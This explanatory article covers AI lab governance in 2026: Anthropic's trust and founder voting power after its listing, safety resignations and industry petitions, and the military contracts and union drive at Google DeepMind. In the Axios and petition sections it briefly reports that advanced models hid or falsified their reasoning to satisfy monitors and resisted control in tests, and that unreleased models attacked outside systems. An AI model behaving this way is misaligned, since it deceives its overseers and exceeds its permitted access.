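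Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor its lawyers' article gives the size of that supermajority. The press has reported a figure of 85 percent, but its effect would depend on whose votes count. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If an amendment needed 85 percent of all shares, those two investors could block it together. If it needed 85 percent of only the shares that vote on ordinary matters, they might have little influence, because both hold stock without such votes.

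After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power comes from Class E stock, a new class for staff other than the founders. It has no economic value and carries votes only on certain special matters. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

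That favours employees who have given up the most personal gain from a high share price, so they may be more willing to accept a costly safety decision. But the employees with the most shares to pledge probably include many who joined early and are loyal to the founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff could help the founders defeat the trust by a lawful vote, if thezvi has read the filing correctly.

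In June, Fortune (2026) described the work of academic critics who consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but object that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. The critics wrote before Anthropic published its prospectus. According to thezvi, the trustees have more to fear from the company's employees than from its investors.

Under the trust agreement, the company can also go to court to enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. An employee with a few thousand shares would presumably have to join a much larger group. If the trustees neglected the mission, those with a clear right to sue would therefore include large investors and the company the trustees are supposed to watch.

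For three years outsiders had to judge these arrangements mainly from summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. The listing forced the company to publish much more, including 33 exhibits to the October filing. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that the exhibits show that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The cap limits how much of the company one of its biggest commercial partners can acquire. Amodei's voting right, however, means that shares passing from private owners to the charities can still add to the chief executive's votes.

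### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that the sale raised about $93.5 billion, most of which went to the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock, which ordinarily has no vote. Members of the public hold Class A stock, which has one vote per share.

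The co-founders hold their single Class F share through a separate company, Founder LLC. The share keeps 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the whole 50.1 percent.

Suppose the founders disagree about a candidate for one of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark support her. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah and every other shareholder oppose her. The table uses the founders' holdings at the end of September, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the revised prospectus. Its total of about 13.3 billion shares is the $1.1 trillion valuation divided by the offer price.

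| Who votes | Shares | Part of the total vote | For or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 1 Class F share | 50.1% | For |
| The four founders who support her | 973 million | 3.7% | For |
| The three founders who oppose her | 729 million | 2.7% | Against |
| Everyone else | About 11.6 billion | 43.5% | Against |

She wins by about 54 percent to 46, although her four supporters own only about 7 percent of the company. They would have won even if they owned no shares. These figures are approximate because the founders' holdings include some stock options and shares they have not yet received. The real margin would probably be wider, because the table counts Class N shares as votes against her, although their holders could not vote them.

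Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that, according to the final prospectus, Founder LLC generally divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders if the founders cannot form a majority and enough of those shareholders take part. If the founders split 3–3 and one abstained, the other shareholders would then decide. Anthropic is less dependent on a single person than SpaceX is, since Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree with him.

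The founders' privilege can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. After that, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E stock for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Founders and employees would lose their special votes, while the trust would keep its seats. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

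The Standard reports that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on the nominating committee. The audit and executive pay committees have only independent directors.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus's warning to investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests over the short, medium or long term. Shareholders who bought after reading this warning would find it harder to claim that Anthropic had misled them if it later held back a profitable model. But thezvi thought the filing as a whole played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

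### When staff can sell

Most employees cannot sell their shares freely yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. The founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company may have to wait a full year.

An employee with 20,000 vested shares could have sold 2,000 of them on 20 November for about $178,000 before tax. The value of her other 18,000 shares, $1.6 million that day, would still depend on Anthropic's reputation. If she publicly raised a serious concern that winter and the share price fell by a fifth, she would lose about $320,000 on paper, with no way to sell beforehand. By next summer she should be able to sell most of her remaining shares, and would then have much less at stake if she spoke out.

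American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the company has not published. An employee who knows of a serious, undisclosed problem with a model might therefore be unable to sell shares legally until Anthropic discloses it, even after the waiting period ends. This could keep safety staff in particular financially dependent on the company for longer than their colleagues.

### What happens to a safety concern

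The formal route for raising a safety concern is through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for testing models and deciding which safeguards they need.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an engineer who discovered that her team had left out a required test before a release could report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic promised to protect people who made such reports from retaliation, to investigate possible breaches and to correct those it confirmed. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. Complaints about the officer's conduct could go to one or more directors instead.

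Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as the officer in October 2024. Both are co-founders with a vote in Founder LLC. Kaplan is senior enough to get a release delayed, while a compliance manager several levels down might not be. He also held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. An engineer who reported a skipped test to Kaplan would be reporting it to one of the seven people who control Anthropic's general shareholder vote.

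The trustees had less direct access to her report than the board did. Under the 2024 policy, when the chief executive and the officer decided to go ahead with a model that had needed a full assessment, they shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trustees could object, but the policy gave them no power to block the release. It also did not require the officer to tell them about individual breaches. They would learn of the engineer's missing test only if a director mentioned it, the officer chose to include it, or they asked.

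Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an employee should check the current text before relying on any of these steps. The company now produces risk reports on its models, and thesythesis.ai claims in a blog post, *The Filing*, that the trust can request an external review of them. If that is correct, the trustees can get technical advice that does not come from management, which would partly make up for the lack of AI specialists among them. METR's employees at Anthropic could also notice if a test is missing.

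### How much the trust constrains Anthropic

The trustees have powers that few outsiders have over any AI company. They could remove directors who ignored their concerns and elect others willing to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders' 50.1 percent would not count in those elections. But one of the four directors the trust elects needs further approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone else's agreement.

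The trustees' power to replace directors can also affect the company without being used. Directors who know they could be replaced may ask harder questions about a release, and managers may prepare better answers. This influence would leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot conclude that the trust has had no effect from how little it has visibly done.

They cannot conclude that it works, either. The trustees have never publicly removed a director or opposed management on a question of safety. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, or they may have been too few, and had too little technical knowledge, to challenge one. thezvi expects the trust to promote good governance but does not regard it as an AI safety body. The trust's recent choices for the board support this view, since Hastings and Narasimhan are experienced chief executives from other industries.

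After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. If he meant that nobody could suddenly remove a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weaker safeguard than one would expect from its formal powers.

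If Anthropic's staff sided with the chief executive, the trustees would face much the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors did. They could probably win such a dispute only if the founders were divided or the danger was very clear. The trustees' position would improve once most of the founders had left and the Class F and Class E votes had expired, but thezvi expects that to happen well after the time when Anthropic expects the most dramatic advances in AI.

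## Resignations from Anthropic and the collective warnings of 2026

A group of OpenAI employees resigned and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Press accounts, such as NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, usually say they wanted to build AI more carefully. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, gave a more practical reason on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, saying it was more productive to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. He denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because the company sold products.

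Public resignations over safety were rare at Anthropic itself until 2026, when two researchers left within seven months of each other.

### Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation on X on 9 February and wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI and other crises. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he also said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

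NE Herald's *'World in peril'* reported that many commentators took this to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety. Sharma did not name a decision he thought wrong, so the inference rests on one general sentence. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's footnotes and his plan to become "invisible" and study poetry. The value of any equity he gave up is not public, and no legislature appears to have called him to testify.

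Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and that he found its efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

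On 8 September Coxon wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates the thread into Turkish, also reports his view that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American labs more feasible, though preventing a global race might take a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

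Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

Anthropic staff must stay six months to receive their first instalment of equity, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. He could therefore say that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. His package is not public, but on a hypothetical grant of $4 million vesting evenly over four years, the first six months would be worth $500,000.

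He kept his equity in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he called it "blood money" but said he liked money, and people on social media ridiculed him. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any. The stake gave him a possible reason to damage Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but he had accused OpenAI just as harshly, which could have harmed his own interests.

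When Sharma left, Anthropic lost a leader of its research on safeguards. Coxon, by contrast, stopped working on making models more capable, which is the work he wanted the industry to slow down. One researcher's departure is unlikely to make much difference to either kind of work, but not every "safety resignation" is a loss to safety.

### Lawmakers' response

Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views within two days, according to Axios. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread highly concerning, and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu used it to promote a bill for an AI kill switch, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons business committee said it had invited Coxon to give evidence, according to Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher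 behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026). Coxon does not appear to have done so by early December.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. He said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He considered a kill switch useful in the short term but wanted frontier models to be developed more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after the council warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

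The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI declined because she considered even a 1 percent risk unacceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control, as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but Dwyer had given the council a standard it could hold OpenAI to.

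### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people in the industry believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger thought current models posed little risk and believed Anthropic was trying its best. He therefore did not endorse Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

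Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that concern increased with seniority. He said companies kept building because they faced commercial pressure and feared less responsible competitors. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Neither man appears to have lost his job over these posts, and the press still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November, so employees can evidently say such things there. But Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, so Hubinger's estimate did not challenge management. His admission that there was no plan was bolder, because it came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded to Coxon's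 accusations by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. An employee publicly opposing a particular launch would better test the company's tolerance.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees across the industry issued a joint warning in the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which Jasmine Wang of OpenAI signed. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signers feared that automating AI research would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

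Those tools would presumably include ways to check how much computing power each lab is using and rules for when everyone must slow down. The petition does not specify them or ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considered this restraint an important reason so many people signed. Someone who doubted that a slowdown was necessary could still want the option.

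The site listed 1,171 signers at first. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified names on 30 July, and the total later approached 1,400. Wang guessed that this total was 8 to 10 percent of frontier lab employees, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,500. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees two months later, which would leave about 9,000 to 12,000 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI staff and several smaller companies.

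The guess is plausible if it excludes the rest of Google, Meta and Microsoft, but nobody has published the figures needed to check it. Including everyone at those companies puts the share well below 1 percent. Headcounts also change quickly. Anthropic had only a little over 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Even an exact percentage would not measure how many people agreed, because some who did may have been afraid to sign the petition or may never have seen it.

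The signers included senior industry leaders, so this was not a staff revolt. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) lists Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools, and it had suggested in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), and Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely.

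The companies risked little by endorsing the petition because it asked the government to act first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem they say they face. Suppose two labs would both prefer to slow down together for six months. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff, and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Each lab therefore keeps going, whatever it expects the other to do. Both can sincerely support a binding agreement and still keep racing until there is one. An agreement might also benefit the leading companies commercially if it stopped smaller ones from catching up.

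John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws similarly called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). Unlike the petition, their proposal would have required the companies themselves to act.

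### What insiders told Axios in November

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

The sources said some models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct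 knowledge feared their companies would put profit first.

Mills's two dozen sources are enough to establish that a serious argument was going on, but not how many employees held each view. Mills did not say how many of them worked at each company, and some people who described the debates worked at neither. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, they would be about half a percent of its staff. Alarmed people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

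The technical claims are harder to assess, because the article does not identify the models, describe the tests or give the failure rate. A model that wrote a misleading explanation once in 10,000 attempts would be a different problem from one that did so once in ten. The article's overall account is still credible, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack and Hubinger had described the lack of a plan under his own name. If the sources are right, OpenAI may already have trained models that fall short of the standard Dwyer gave the New York council in October.

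An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its statement that staff are worried. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* pointed out that Mills's article included no response from executives to the allegation about profits.

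Anthropic's reply contains a good argument against one remedy its own staff were discussing. If a company stops selling its best models but uses them to build the next ones, customers can't misuse them, but a model could still escape from a test environment, and outsiders learn less about what the models can do.

Greg Casar, the congressman who had written to Sam Altman about the dismissed researchers, said the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly. That would let lawmakers question them about the tests, but the employees would probably have to give up their anonymity.

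### Leaving or staying to object

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes people stay longer, which gives voice more time to succeed. Hirschman saw a danger in easy exit, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. But voice is also stronger when managers believe the critic might leave.

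Two arguments for leaving an AI lab are that it withdraws skilled labour and that it makes a warning more believable. Coxon's claim that insiders are frightened carried more weight because he had given up money to make it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep staff. He wants more employees to object loudly from inside, and some to quit and speak publicly.

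Someone who stays can see test results, influence the design of safeguards and notice when managers mislead the public. If Hubinger left Anthropic, his replacement might be less worried or less willing to say so. Hirschman's point about products that affect everyone also applies, because an employee who thinks a model could kill everyone does not escape the danger by changing jobs. She therefore has a reason to stay wherever she can do the most to reduce it.

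This argument is weak because it can justify staying however bad a lab becomes. The worse the lab gets, the more it seems to need responsible staff. Coxon objected to the same reasoning from Anthropic, which justifies building dangerous technology partly by arguing that others would build it less carefully. Employees who stay also accumulate equity, and they can't easily tell how much that affects their judgment. As a safeguard, they can decide in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed a required test, and tell a colleague.

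Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. But three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers. Whatever the company's reasons, staff considering Coxon's appeal could see that they might also lose their jobs if they objected from inside.

### Did the warnings change any company's decision?

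Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all supported a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. He may have affected the timing of their support and the public attention it received, but their basic position predated his resignation. Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace development, and Amodei had signed the petition that month.

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is similar. Days after Coxon's post, Altman called a listing that year inadvisable because of growing concerns about AI safety. The Hebrew-language Globes article *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. The second is more likely, since Nolan wrote the day after Coxon's post that OpenAI's timetable had slipped towards 2027.

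Nolan also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer "partly in response" to the concerns behind the July petition. This is the most direct claim that collective warnings affected model development. But both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which would have been reason enough to pause. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August.

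Criticism has had clearer effects when it concerned a particular document. OpenAI withdrew its exit agreement in 2024 within days of its publication. In 2026, after critics attacked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated, the company's head of federal affairs said it would revise part of the text, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Companies can rewrite a document cheaply, but slowing down could cost them billions. OpenAI's staff have clearly forced a decision of that size only once, in November 2023, when they brought back Altman.

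Some critics doubt that the warnings were meant to slow AI development. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned, and Nolan observed that they were trying to balance their safety messages with the need to win customers.

Coxon anticipated this objection, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives tone down their fears in public to appear reasonable and express them more strongly in private. Outsiders cannot check that, but the fear is not confined to people with a commercial interest in AI. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. Marketing also explains some warnings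 better than others. Vague talk of enormous power might help a company raise money, but the company gains little when a senior researcher admits that it has no plan for controlling its product, or when employees tell a reporter that their executives are out of touch.

Even a sincere warning can help the company. Anthropic's listing went ahead ten weeks after Coxon's resignation and was the biggest ever, according to The Standard. Investors may have taken the warning as evidence of a powerful product, or they may not have believed it.

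## Google DeepMind and the right to refuse military work

The main argument at Google DeepMind has been about how armed forces may use its existing AI, rather than the fears about more capable AI that led Jacob Coxon to leave Anthropic. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Some of her former colleagues want the right to refuse such work without losing their jobs.

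### DeepMind's place inside Google

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. When the founders sold the company, Google promised them that it would keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work and set up an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members or any of its decisions, and the board reportedly met only once.

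The founders then spent years trying to win legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed several structures, including one like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and had covered its large losses, so the founders had little to bargain with beyond threatening to leave.

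In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined lab builds the Gemini models. It no longer has its own chief executive. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run it, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

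Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles government relations. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Outside the lab, the team may feel less pressure from launch dates, but it will probably also hear less about what the lab is building, and its new division has its own reasons to please government customers.

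Under DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability can go on general release only after a governance body approves its safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. The named bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three are internal, so Google can reorganise them as it likes. The framework covers dangers such as help with cyberattacks but gives the councils no say over which customers Google serves, so an engineer who objects to a targeting contract cannot use it to stop the contract.

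### From Project Maven to the 2025 principles

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI through Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a petition, and several resigned. Google withdrew in 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, which adds that the US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war. Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In 2018 DeepMind signed a pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

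A much smaller group also forced a change in 2018. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that Google had postponed it. They had no legal right to refuse, but they were influential and acted together.

The principles did not end Google's military business. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract bars both companies from denying services to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Breese also cites leaked training materials that listed face detection and object tracking among the tools available to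 Israeli departments, including the defence ministry.

In April 2024, employees protesting against Nimbus staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) and about 20 more in the following days. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, but organisers said some had not been involved. Dismissed workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise.

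About 200 DeepMind staff, or 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that urged the lab to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They also wanted a new body to keep military customers away from DeepMind's technology. An anonymous developer told The National that management ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and answered questions at staff meetings with "non-answers" from the communications team.

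Google removed the commitment on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague said that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles, but staff can no longer argue that a contract breaks its rules simply because it is for weapons.

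### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

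Hundreds of Google employees and dozens from OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. At DeepMind, the safety researcher Alex Turner, who blogs as turntrout, organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed it. Turner also asked Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and Dean did.

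OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately after the break with Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, deserved more deliberation. OpenAI said its agreement excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

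Turner expected Google to be next. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he sent Hassabis a proposal for ethical limits on a contract, with 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it. Senior managers insisted that Google would not sign a deal, but in late April it did. According to Breese, the deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. Turner resigned, and he says the deal's restrictions are even weaker than those in OpenAI's contract.

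In an essay for Transformer, Turner blames Dean in particular. He argues that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never made the threat. Turner also argues that the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons still binds everyone who signed it, so signers should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge or why they no longer hold to it, or else quit.

Dean did leave in August, to co-found a research company in which Alphabet invested. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the day it announced his departure and Hassabis's new role, according to Nolan. At the $3.5 trillion market value that Breese gives, the fall was worth about $175 billion, far more than Google could expect to earn from one Pentagon contract. The fall may have had more to do with Hassabis or with the delays to Google's next model, but it suggests that a resignation threat from someone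 so senior would have put some pressure on Google. It is much less certain that a threat would have stopped the deal, because the Pentagon made similar agreements with seven companies and refusing would have put Google at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Ordinary employees had less influence. More than 600 of Google's roughly 190,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai against the contract, or about 0.3 percent, compared with nearly 5 percent for the Maven petition. Fewer may have objected this time, but the 2024 dismissals had also given people a reason not to sign.

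Liguori was one of the 600. Her project used AI to route electricity more efficiently, and she knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined in 2023. In August 2025, after maternity leave, she wrote to her team about the contract and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, those containing the word "genocide" disappeared because they broke a rule against "aggressive language". HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

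### The union drive in London

In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a vote among DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU, 98 percent were in favour. There had been no vote among staff as a whole, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so headlines such as Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) overstated what had happened.

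The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project. To press these demands, staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly.

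On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to staff for and against a union and had acted in good faith throughout.

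Google has been more accommodating to a third union, Prospect. In early November it agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

By 1 December organisers expected a vote soon. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) puts the number of staff the union would represent at 1,200, compared with 1,000 in earlier reports. The unions need more votes for than against. Organisers hope that over half the staff will take part. If just over half do, 301 votes in favour could be enough.

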